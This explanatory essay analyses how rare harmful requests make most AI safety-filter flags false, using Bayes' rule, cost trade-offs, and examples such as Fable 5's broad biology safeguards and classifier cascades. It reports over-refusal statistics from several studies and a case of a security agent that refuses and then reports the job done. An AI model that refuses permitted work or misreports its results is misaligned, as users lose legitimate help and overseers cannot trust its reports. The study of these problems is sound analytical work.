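# Base rates and the cost of filtering rare harmful requests to AI models

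## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Companies that offer AI models to the public often add automatic filters to stop the few people who want help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Almost everyone else uses the same models for ordinary work, so most of the people a filter stops may be innocent, even if it judges individual requests quite accurately. Some people argue from this that filters waste much of a model's usefulness, and that developers would do better to change how the model itself tends to behave.

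The American company Anthropic gave its model Claude Fable 5 safeguards to keep advanced biological help from anyone trying to build a weapon. In early July 2026, users were posting screenshots in which these safeguards had blocked or flagged simple biology questions, reportedly including how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). A user who asked about mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, received a basic answer and a notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now". Screenshots on social media are weak evidence of how often this happened, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate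 users.

### Where the safeguards sit

An input filter checks a user's request before the model replies. An output filter checks the reply, often while the model is still producing it, and can cut it short. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that uses one of each. Both are classifiers, smaller AI models that sort text into allowed and disallowed. To train them, Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. The company then used its model Claude to generate many example requests and answers from the list. It also trained the classifiers on a fixed set of harmless queries to limit false alarms.

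Some answers look harmless when read without the question, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried an exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together and rechecks the answer in batches as it grows. Testers trying to break the systems found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against separate filters and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is about half the first, though it is uncertain because it rests on only two cases. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they arranged their filters in a cascade, in which a cheaper filter screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate one. A flag at the first stage therefore leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

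A filter may also check more than what the user typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks on Fable 5 cover stored memory, search results and files, so a passage in an attached document can trigger a block.

Trained refusals come from the model itself. The developer trains it to decline certain requests, and it does so without a second system.

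Input filters, output filters and exchange classifiers are all output-level patches, meaning safeguards that inspect requests or answers and block some without changing the model. A disposition-level fix changes what the model itself tends to do, usually through training. Cunningham and colleagues also built filters that read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. These filters are still patches, because the model would answer the same way if someone switched them off.

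OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, applied a disposition-level fix to its model GPT-5. Earlier models had learned either to comply or to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the new training, which scores each practice answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness and uses the product of the two scores as the reward. An unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little. A model trained this way tends to give general guidance on a risky subject where earlier models would have answered in full or refused outright.

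When a filter flags a request, the system may refuse it or use a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model to answer instead. Most blocked questions on Fable 5 are handled this second way. Developers can also deliberately set a filter to block some requests that are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests a safety margin. Over-refusal is when the model itself, rather than a filter, refuses a request it should have answered.

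### Counting a thousand requests

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and a filter screens them all. The counts are imaginary.

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 970 | 971 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate (π) is the share of all requests that are harmful, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The true positive rate (t), or recall, is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags, 9 of 10, or 90%. The false positive rate (f) is the share of benign requests that it flags, 20 of 990, or about 2%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, 9 of 29, or about 31%. The flag rate (F) is the share of all requests that the filter flags, 29 in 1,000, or 2.9%.

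People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are mistaken, because both are calculated from the same 20 wrongly flagged benign requests. The false positive rate is those 20 as a share of all benign requests, which is 2%, while the share of mistaken flags is those 20 as a share of all flagged requests, which is 69%. A developer who advertises the 2% figure and a user who complains about the 69% figure may be describing the same filter.

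Overall accuracy is of little use for judging a filter when harmful requests are rare. The filter in the table classifies 979 of every 1,000 requests correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would classify 990 correctly and stop no harm.

Papers report these rates under different names. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a set of security tests for language models, measures a "false refusal rate", the percentage of benign prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for unsafe ones. This is the false positive rate of the model's own refusals. Cunningham and colleagues report a "refusal rate" on live traffic, which is a flag rate because it counts every exchange that the filter flags, rightly or wrongly.

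### The argument in four steps

1. Harmful requests are rare among all the requests that a widely used model receives.
2. So most of the requests that a filter flags are benign.
3. So filters cost a great deal of usefulness.
4. So developers should prefer fixes to the model's dispositions.

Each "so" brings in a premise of its own, and a reader can accept or reject each step separately.

The first claim is that most real use is benign. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025), a comparison of safety filters, assumes this, and few would dispute it for a general chat product. It may not hold for a service that sells a model to professional security testers, because many of their requests will resemble attacks. A developer there would have to measure the share of benign requests before relying on the claim.

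The second step follows from the first by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, but only if the false positive rate is not also tiny. If the false positive rate in the table were 0.1% instead of 2%, the filter would flag about one benign request for every nine harmful ones. Stefan Axelsson applied the same reasoning in 2000 to software that monitors computer networks for intruders, and Erbacher (2022) argued in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the problem persisted two decades later.

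The third step concerns how many people a filter flags and what each of them loses, rather than who is among the flagged. In the table, most flags are wrong, yet 970 of the 990 benign requests pass untouched. How much is lost through the other 20 depends on the topic and on what follows the flag, since a user loses more from a refusal than from a good answer by a slightly weaker model. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), several experts thought filtering could work for weapons and cybersecurity, where harmful content is easier to define, but many doubted it would work for vaguer harms such as bias. Several also warned that overzealous filtering could hinder legitimate uses.

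Someone can accept the second step and still defend the filter. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of software that looks for malicious commands on computers, reports far more false alarms than expected and attributes them to the low base rate. It still recommends tolerating the false alarms and having human analysts sift through them, because tuning the detector to avoid them would risk missing real attacks. That advice suits a company security team with analysts, but it applies less well to a chatbot because the user is waiting for an answer.

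The fourth step compares filtering with changing a model's dispositions, but the first three steps describe only filtering. The comparison therefore needs another premise, that changing dispositions would prevent about as much harm while burdening benign users less. Trained refusals misfire too, which is why *CyberSecEval 2* measures a false refusal rate. Someone could also accept that a filter heavily burdens benign users and keep it anyway because the harm it prevents would be catastrophic. This was Anthropic's reason for blocking nearly all of biology on Fable 5. Developers can also use both approaches. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that if one fails, the others can still work. In practice, the fourth step is then about how much to rely on the filter and how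 much on training.

### Three things "harmful" can mean

All of these numbers rest on a sorting of requests into harmful and benign, and people sort them in different ways.

"Harmful" may refer to the user's intent, meaning that a request is harmful if the person behind it means to do damage. Nobody can read that intent directly from the text, and Yuan and colleagues show that wording can be a poor guide to it. They gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical figures about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It answered the neutrally phrased one in full and refused the blunter one. The researchers concede that intent is partly a matter of judgement, and that their automatic intent classifier leans towards rating requests as suspicious.

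The word may instead refer to the content of the answer, meaning whether it would materially help someone do damage, whoever asked. A dual-use request, whose answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, can be harmful in one sense but not the other. Anthropic's example is live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle this difference, using 115 sets of prompts. Each set keeps one task fixed and varies only the apparent intent, in a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had about the same average safety, but GPT-5.4 more often stayed safe on all three versions of the same task. Across the models tested, safety was also less consistent on requests for explanation or troubleshooting than on requests for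 a plan, so dangerous content does not always look like a set of instructions. The scores are best treated as rough, because they came from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was itself among the models tested.

The base rate, false positive rate and precision all depend on whether requests are judged by intent or by content. In the table, the 10 harmful requests came from people with bad intent. If 15 of the 20 wrongly flagged requests came from honest researchers who wanted dangerous information, and no other benign user asked for any, then those 15 flags are correct when judged by content. With the same filter and the same 29 flags, the base rate rises from 1% to 2.5%, the false positive rate falls from 2% to about 0.5%, and precision rises from 31% to 83%. Anthropic counts in roughly this way. It defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope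 of what it intends to block, and it places dual-use research inside that scope. By that definition, flagging a drug developer's dual-use question is not an error, though losing the answer harms the developer just as much.

Finally, "harmful" may refer to the model's own misconduct, such as deceiving the user or taking actions that nobody authorised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats misuse by people and failures of the model separately, listing cyberattacks and weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions.

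The strength of the argument's fourth step depends on which meaning is used. If the problem is the user's intent, training gives the model no more information about the user than a filter has, since both receive the same text. If the problem is the content, training has an advantage, because a model can leave out the dangerous detail and still help with the rest, while a simple filter can only pass or block. The case for changing the model's dispositions is most direct when the fault is the model's own, because training then acts on the cause. But the first step no longer supports that case, since a model can misbehave in response to an innocent request. For a filter that monitors the model's conduct, the relevant base rate is the share of the model's own actions that are misconduct, which can't be inferred from the rarity of malicious users.

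## Why most flags are false when harm is rare

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests and 1 in 10,000 of them is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 benign ones. A filter with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 950 of the harmful requests and 99,990 of the benign ones. Only 950 of its 100,940 flags would be correct, so its precision would be about 0.9%, even though it classifies 99% of benign requests correctly.

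### Bayes' rule for a filter

The calculation works for any number of requests. The harmful requests that the filter flags are a share πt of all requests, because π of all requests are harmful and the filter flags t of those. The benign requests that it flags are a share (1 − π)f. Precision is the harmful share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' rule. It is easier to use in the form of odds, which compare harmful requests with benign ones instead of with the total. Before the filter runs, the odds that a request is harmful are π to 1 − π, or 1 to 9,999 in the example. A flag multiplies those odds by t/f:

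odds that a flagged request is harmful = π/(1 − π) × t/f

Statisticians call t/f the likelihood ratio. It is how many times more likely the filter is to flag a harmful request than a benign one. In the example it is 95, so a flag raises the odds that a request is harmful from 1:9,999 to about 1:105. A flag is strong evidence, since a flagged request is about 94 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, but the request is still probably benign because harmful requests are so rare.

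Half of the flags are correct when the false positive rate f equals t × π/(1 − π), which is about π × t when harm is rare. If f is higher than that, most flags are false. In the example, the threshold is about 0.0095%, or one benign request in roughly 10,500, so the filter would have to make about 105 times fewer mistakes on benign requests to reach it. Catching more of the harmful requests would hardly help, because precision would still be only about 1% even if the filter caught all 1,000.

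The table gives the precision of a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests.

| Base rate | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 49% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.7% |

The same values recur along the diagonals because a base rate ten times lower cancels the benefit of a false positive rate ten times lower. A developer can often reduce f by setting the filter to flag only the most suspicious requests, but the filter then misses more harmful requests. If a stricter setting cut f to 0.01% and t to 60%, precision in the 10-million-request example would rise to 37.5%, but the filter would miss 400 harmful requests instead of 50.

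Welsh police had the same problem in 2017, when they used face-recognition software to look for persons of interest at a football final in Cardiff. According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, the software scanned about 170,000 faces and flagged 2,470, of which 2,297 were mistakes. Only 7% of the flags were right, although the software wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of the people it scanned.

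### A limit that outsiders can calculate

Outsiders rarely know t or f for a deployed filter. To measure either on real traffic, someone has to work out which requests were truly harmful, including those that the filter let through. The flag rate F is easier to obtain because the developer only has to count flags, and some developers publish it. Since F is the sum πt + (1 − π)f, the formula for precision shortens to πt/F. No filter can catch more than all of the harmful requests, so t is at most 1, and

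precision ≤ π/F

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful and a filter flags 0.05% of all requests. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful and the filter flags 5,000. Even if it catches all 100 harmful requests, its precision is only 2%. The other 4,900 flags are false, even though the filter wrongly flags only about 1 benign request in 2,000.

To use this limit, an outsider needs a reasonable upper estimate of π and must define harm as the filter's designers do. The limit also doesn't restrict the share of flags that are correct when harmful requests outnumber flags. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, the 10 million would include 10,000 harmful ones, and all 5,000 flags could be correct. The flag rate would then limit recall to 50%, because there would be only half as many flags as harmful requests.

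### Axelsson's intrusion detectors

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms limit the performance of intrusion detectors more than missed attacks do. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test for it.

He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers produce a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. So 20 records in a million contain traces of an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. One security officer, who probably has other duties, has to respond to the alarms.

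If the detector caught every intrusion and its false alarm rate were 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% would be. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer would face about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate had to be about 1 in 100,000 or lower.

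That requirement depends partly on how many false alarms a person will put up with. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so the fuller journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), drew on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false.

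In 1999 Axelsson doubted that even detectors with explicit rules about forbidden behaviour could meet his requirement while still catching half of all intrusions. A year later he compared the requirement with published test results. Detectors that flag unusual behaviour had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, but the best entrant in an evaluation for DARPA, a research agency of the US military, came close to meeting the requirement. However, the evaluation used simulated traffic, and its detectors caught far fewer of the attacks that were new to them. Axelsson concluded that nobody had yet shown whether detectors could meet the requirement.

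His figure of 1 in 100,000 does not apply directly to chat models, because it depends on a base rate he called subjective and on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, while a chat filter usually acts without anyone reading the alarm. His more general advice, that designers should compare the false alarm rate with the expected number of real attacks, is still useful. He also predicted that the problem would get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. A chat model whose ordinary use grows faster than its misuse would face the same trend.

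Later work on intrusion detection looked for alternatives to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same premise that few users are hackers, and proposes waiting-time policies, under which a company does not act on each signal as it arrives. Another option is to check each flagged case again.

### What a second filter adds

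Suppose a second filter rechecks every request that the first one flagged in the 10-million-request example. It also flags 95% of harmful requests and 1% of benign ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first filter's. It confirms about 903 of the 950 correct flags and about 1,000 of the 99,990 false ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to 47%, while recall falls from 95% to 90%. In the odds form, each flag has a likelihood ratio of 95, so two flags multiply the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 by 95 × 95, giving about 0.9 to 1.

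The ratios multiply only if the two filters' errors are independent given the true label. Among benign requests, a flag from the first filter must not make a flag from the second any more likely, and the same must hold among harmful requests. Two good filters can meet this condition and still agree often, because both will flag many of the harmful requests and pass most of the benign ones.

The condition is hard to meet in practice, because two filters trained on similar examples are likely to wrongly flag the same benign requests, such as a virology student's question about a dangerous pathogen. Suppose the second filter flags 1% of ordinary benign requests but 30% of the benign requests that the first filter wrongly flagged. About 30,000 false flags then remain, and precision is about 3%. A copy of the first filter would remove no false flags. To learn how much a second filter will help,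 a developer therefore needs to test it on benign requests that the first filter wrongly flagged.

Agreement between classifiers on real messages is hard to interpret without knowing which messages were harmful. *WildChat* (2024) collected more than a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT through a free service and ran two toxicity classifiers on the users' messages. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of the messages, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05%, and 3.73% were flagged by both. If their flags had been unrelated, both would have flagged only about 0.5% of the messages.

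This overlap does not show that the classifiers make the same mistakes, because a toxic message should set off both. The researchers read examples that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each classifier was missing material that the other caught. Flagging a message when either classifier flags it would therefore catch more harm. Requiring both to flag it, as happens when a second filter rechecks the first one's flags, would usually leave fewer false flags.

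A second check is most useful when it uses information the first did not, such as the model's answer or the earlier conversation. The first check can then be crude. Anthropic used two checks to search about 481 million transcripts for cybersecurity incidents involving its own models. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed these and rediscovered the four incidents the company already knew about. Nearly all of the first scan's flags were false leads, but each one required only another automated review.

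### Why the base rate is uncertain

All of these calculations take π as given, but developers have to estimate it, usually with a classifier that makes mistakes of its own. The share of requests that a classifier flags is F, not π. If a developer knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct for them by rearranging the formula for F:

π = (F − f) / (t − f)

When harm is rare, this correction is very sensitive to small errors in f. In the 10-million-request example, F is about 1.009%, and nearly all of those flags are false. A developer who believed that f was 0.9% instead of 1% would estimate the base rate at about 1 in 860, nearly twelve times the true value. If the developer believed that f was 1.1%, the formula would give a negative number of harmful requests.

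OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that this problem affects its own figures. The company estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. It cautioned that small differences in method could change these numbers considerably. In a footnote, it compared its detection system to a test for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, and accepted some false positives in order to find enough real cases. These figures describe people in distress, so they cannot serve as a base rate for malicious requests.

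The rate also depends on whether messages or people are counted. Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent appeared in 0.05% of messages, but 0.15% of the people active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The share of people is three times as high, despite the narrower definition, because a person who sends many messages is counted after only one such conversation. Precision calculated per message therefore cannot be compared with precision calculated per user.

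Public collections of conversations give much higher rates, mostly because they count different things. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gathered a million conversations from a free website and counted a conversation as unsafe if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged any message in it. By that measure 54,427 conversations, or about 5%, were unsafe, and the researchers suspected that the tool had missed more. But the reported categories were sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm, and well over half of the flagged conversations contained sexual content. In *WildChat*, almost 89% of the user messages that the same tool flagged were sexual. A filter meant to stop help with biological weapons would face a far lower base rate on the same websites.

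The share of messages flagged also depends on who uses a service. The *WildChat* researchers ran OpenAI's tool over their own data and other collections. It flagged 6.05% of user messages in their data, almost forty times the 0.16% it flagged in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. The researchers suggest that their service may have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site with registration, because it did not require an account. People are probably less likely to share conversations of that kind.

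A filter can change the base rate. Someone who expects a refusal may go elsewhere, which lowers the share of harmful requests, or may try many rewordings, which raises it. A low base rate on a filtered service is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the developer removed the filter.

Harm is also unevenly spread across subjects. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for the potential to undermine users' own judgement, which is a different kind of harm from malicious requests. Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Software development made up about 40% of use but very little of the risk. An average over all conversations would therefore overestimate the risk for a coding tool and underestimate it for a service that people mainly use to discuss their personal lives.

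A positive test means more for a patient with a telling rash than for someone picked at random, as Scientific American points out. Limiting a filter to one risky subject could similarly raise the share of requests that are harmful, but it would probably raise the false positive rate too, because ordinary biology questions, for example, resemble dangerous ones more closely than recipes or travel plans do. Suppose that 100,000 of the 10 million requests concern biology and that half of the 1,000 harmful requests are among them. With t and f unchanged, precision within biology would be about 32%. If the false positive rate there were 20%, precision would be about 2%.

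Developers also publish counts that readers can't turn into base rates without knowing the total number of accounts or requests. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse cases. Some bans may also be unrelated to harmful requests, since the company can act against people who use its products from unsupported regions.

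The closest published evidence to a base rate for bioweapon requests comes from an error at Anthropic. For eleven months, its bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people produced roughly 133 million exchanges in that time. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message they had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, in which people deliberately play the attacker. Staff read the 62 and found no clear misuse, though a handful were potentially dual-use.

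The scan found no clear case of harmful intent in 133 million exchanges, though it may have found many requests with harmful content among those the red-teamers wrote. It may also have missed some cases, and contractors doing paid work don't represent the public well. But even if one public request in a million came from someone seeking a biological weapon, a filter that caught 95% of those requests would need a false positive rate of about one in a million for half of its flags to be correct.

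## When false flags become a large cost

Scientific American points out that most fire alarms are false, but people keep their alarms because a false one is a small nuisance and a real one can save lives. Mass screening for a rare disease also produces mostly false positives, but doctors avoid it because each one can lead to needless treatment, expense and worry. Filters on AI models could resemble either case, so low precision alone doesn't show that they make the models much less useful.

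### What precision leaves out

A filter's precision depends on the base rate of harmful requests, but the share of benign requests it blocks, f, does not. When harmful requests are rare, a filter can therefore have a precision of 1% while blocking only one in every 2,000 benign requests.

The table shows a filter with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05% on 10 million requests.

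| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 4,995 | 66% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 5,000 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% | 0.05% |

Precision falls more than 300-fold from the top row to the bottom, but benign users would notice no difference. A filter can also have high precision and still block many benign requests. If half of all requests to a service were harmful, a filter that caught 90% of them and wrongly blocked 10% of the benign ones would have a precision of 90%. It would also block benign requests at 200 times the rate in the table.

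Precision is the right figure for judging a person the filter has flagged, for example before closing their account. To learn how much usefulness a filter removes, a developer needs f and the amount lost with each false block.

### The break-even rule

Let C be the cost of blocking one benign request and H the harm averted by blocking one harmful request. Averaged over all requests, the filter averts πtH of harm and imposes a cost of (1 − π)fC. It is worth running if

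πtH > (1 − π)fC

or, rearranged,

H/C > (1 − π)f / (πt)

The right-hand side is the number of false flags for each correct one. In the running example, 1 in 10,000 of 10 million requests is harmful, t is 95% and f is 1%, so the ratio is 99,990 divided by 950, or about 105. The filter reduces total harm if blocking a harmful request prevents more than about 105 times as much harm as a false block causes.

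Doctors use the same rule to work out how a decision weighs one error against another. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because a 20% risk means four unnecessary biopsies for every cancer found. Likewise, a developer who runs the filter in the earlier example treats a harmful answer as at least 105 times as bad as a false block.

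*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* explains that a medical classifier also has to beat the simpler policies of treating everyone and treating no one. For an AI model, treating everyone corresponds to blocking every request, which amounts to withholding the model. The filter in the example lets through 9,899,010 benign requests and misses 50 harmful ones, so withholding the model would be better only if H were more than about 198,000 times C. When H is between 105 and 198,000 times C, the filter is better than either blocking every request or blocking none.

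A filter can be better than nothing and still be too broad. Suppose a narrow setting catches 600 of the 1,000 harmful requests and wrongly flags about 1,000 benign ones. A broader setting catches 350 more harmful requests but adds nearly 99,000 false flags, or about 283 for each extra catch. If H is 200 times C, the broad setting is better than no filter, but the narrow one is better than both. Each time a developer widens a filter, it should weigh the extra harm averted against the burden of the extra false flags.

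Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, apply this comparison to a model's own refusals. They found that attaching a blank picture to a request made some models refuse more often. On three commercial models, refusals of benign requests rose by 2.8 to 6.8 percentage points for every point that harmful answers fell. If there were 9,999 benign requests for each harmful one, a harmful answer would have to be roughly 28,000 to 68,000 times as bad as a false refusal to justify the change. However, the benign requests were chosen to look suspicious, so the calculation would overstate how many false refusals the change adds in ordinary traffic.

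### How much harm a block averts

Many harmful requests would lead to no damage even if the model answered them. H is therefore the damage a successful misuse would do, multiplied by the chance that blocking one request prevents it. A block prevents damage only if the person intends to act, could succeed with the answer but not without it, and doesn't find the same help elsewhere.

If a false block costs a user $1 in lost time, H must exceed about $105 in the running example for the filter to avert more harm than it causes. For a catastrophe that would do $10 billion of damage, perhaps 1 in 100 of the people asking is serious, 1 in 1,000 of those could succeed only with the model's answer, and a block would stop 1 in 10 of those. A block then has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe, so H is $10,000 and the filter averts about 95 times as much harm as it causes. For a fraud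 that would cost its victim $1,000, H would be only $10 even if 1 block in 100 prevented the loss, and the filter would cost about ten times what it saved.

These chances are invented, and developers have little data for better ones. If each of the three guesses about the catastrophe were ten times too high, H would fall to $10 and that filter would fail the test too. Medical statisticians have the same difficulty. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* observes that the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a false positive are usually unknown. Statisticians therefore calculate a medical test's net benefit over a range of thresholds. A developer could similarly calculate the chance of catastrophe below which the filter would cost more than it saves. With $10 billion at stake, that chance is about 1 in 95 million per harmful request blocked.

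H can fall almost to zero when the same help is available elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the danger as help with serious harm that malicious actors could not have received from other sources. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested other models and reported that many less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, an attacker blocked by Fable 5's safeguards could have used one of those models instead.

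Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The harm averted does not seem to justify the extra false flags by itself, but Anthropic had another reason to tighten its safeguards. The US government had responded to the Amazon report by placing export controls on the model, and Anthropic had suspended it for all users.

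The average H also falls if a developer judges requests by their content, because blocking an honest researcher's dangerous question then counts as a correct flag but averts no harm. The researcher loses an answer, and the rule omits that loss because it counts C only for false flags. A developer who counts flags this way should subtract the loss from H.

### What a false block costs

The cost C depends mainly on what follows the flag. C may be small for a refusal if the user can reword the question or look up the answer. If the request falls back to another model, the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Claude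 Opus 4.8, an older model. The gap is only a rough guide to the loss because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. A fallback also reduces H, since an attacker still gets the weaker model's help.

An interruption does more harm when a model is partway through a long task. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Fable 5.1, an updated model that Anthropic released in September 2026. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, and in a typical case it had already run four commands. The user may then lose that work unless a fallback model takes over. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) warn in *Defensive Refusal Bias* of a worse outcome when no person is watching. An automated security agent could fail to protect a computer because of a refusal and still report that it had finished the job.

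If people review the flags, C includes their time. At five minutes each, the 99,990 false flags in the running example would take about 8,300 hours to review. Scientific American makes a similar objection to searching phone records for terrorists. It cites a rough calculation by the security expert Bruce Schneier of tens of millions of false alarms for each real threat, which could waste investigators' attention.

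An account restriction can harm a user far more than a refusal because the user loses later answers on every subject, including those no filter would have flagged.

False blocks can also damage trust, especially when the company hides them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that, without telling users, made the model less effective at helping to develop advanced AI models. After a backlash from researchers, Anthropic decided to make the safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* (2026) argues that users of such a system can't tell whether a poor answer comes from a hard task, a weak prompt or a deliberate restriction. They may then distrust answers that the safeguard never touched, and a count of false flags doesn't include that harm.

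### Small rates over many requests

Regular users make many requests, so even a low false positive rate gives them a fair chance of meeting the filter eventually. If each benign request has the same chance f of a false flag, and the flags are independent, the chance of at least one in n requests is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Cunningham and colleagues report that their newest system flagged 0.05% of live traffic and that an earlier one refused 0.38%. If nearly all the flags were false, these rates are reasonable estimates of f. The table shows the chance that a benign user gets at least one false flag.

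| Benign requests | f = 0.05% | f = 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9% | 32% |
| 500 | 22% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 98% |

The cost may still be small, since someone who makes 1,000 requests at the lower rate would get half a false block on average and, with a fallback, might hardly notice it. The accumulated risk matters more when a single flag has lasting consequences. If any flag ended an automated task of 500 requests, 22% of such tasks would fail at the lower rate and 85% at the higher one. At the lower rate, a company that closed accounts after one flag would shut out 39% of innocent users within their first 1,000 requests.

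Flags are unlikely to be independent, because people tend to ask about the same subjects repeatedly. Campbell and colleagues studied refusals by three models from 2024, using 2,390 prompts that students had written while defending computers in a competition. When a model refused a prompt, it also refused 32.7% of the ten prompts closest to it in meaning, compared with 12.3% when it did not. These were mostly the models' own trained refusals, and the count included vague answers, but a filter that reacts to subject matter would produce similar clusters.

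If the average rate stays the same, clustering means that fewer people ever get a false flag and those who do get more of them. The table's figures are therefore probably too high for someone who mostly asks for recipes and too low for a virologist.

### Who receives the false flags

Suppose clinicians, biologists and security engineers together make 1% of benign requests. If the filter blocks a share f of all benign requests, and these users receive a share s of those false flags, then it blocks a share f × s/0.01 of their requests.

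| False positive rate for all benign requests | Group's rate if it receives half of the false flags | Group's rate if it receives all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 0.38% | 19% | 38% |
| 1% | 50% | 100% |

In the bottom right-hand corner, the filter blocks every request from the group and none from other benign users, yet the average is still 1%.

Campbell and colleagues found that refusal rates can vary widely even within one profession. The models refused 12.2% of the students' prompts overall, but the rate was 43.8% for prompts about securing a system against attack, 34.3% for those about analysing malicious software, and zero for those about reading log files. Zhang and colleagues found a similarly uneven effect when they attached the blank picture. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 2% of neutral requests with or without the picture, but attaching it raised refusals of harmless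 requests on sensitive subjects from 12% to 63%.

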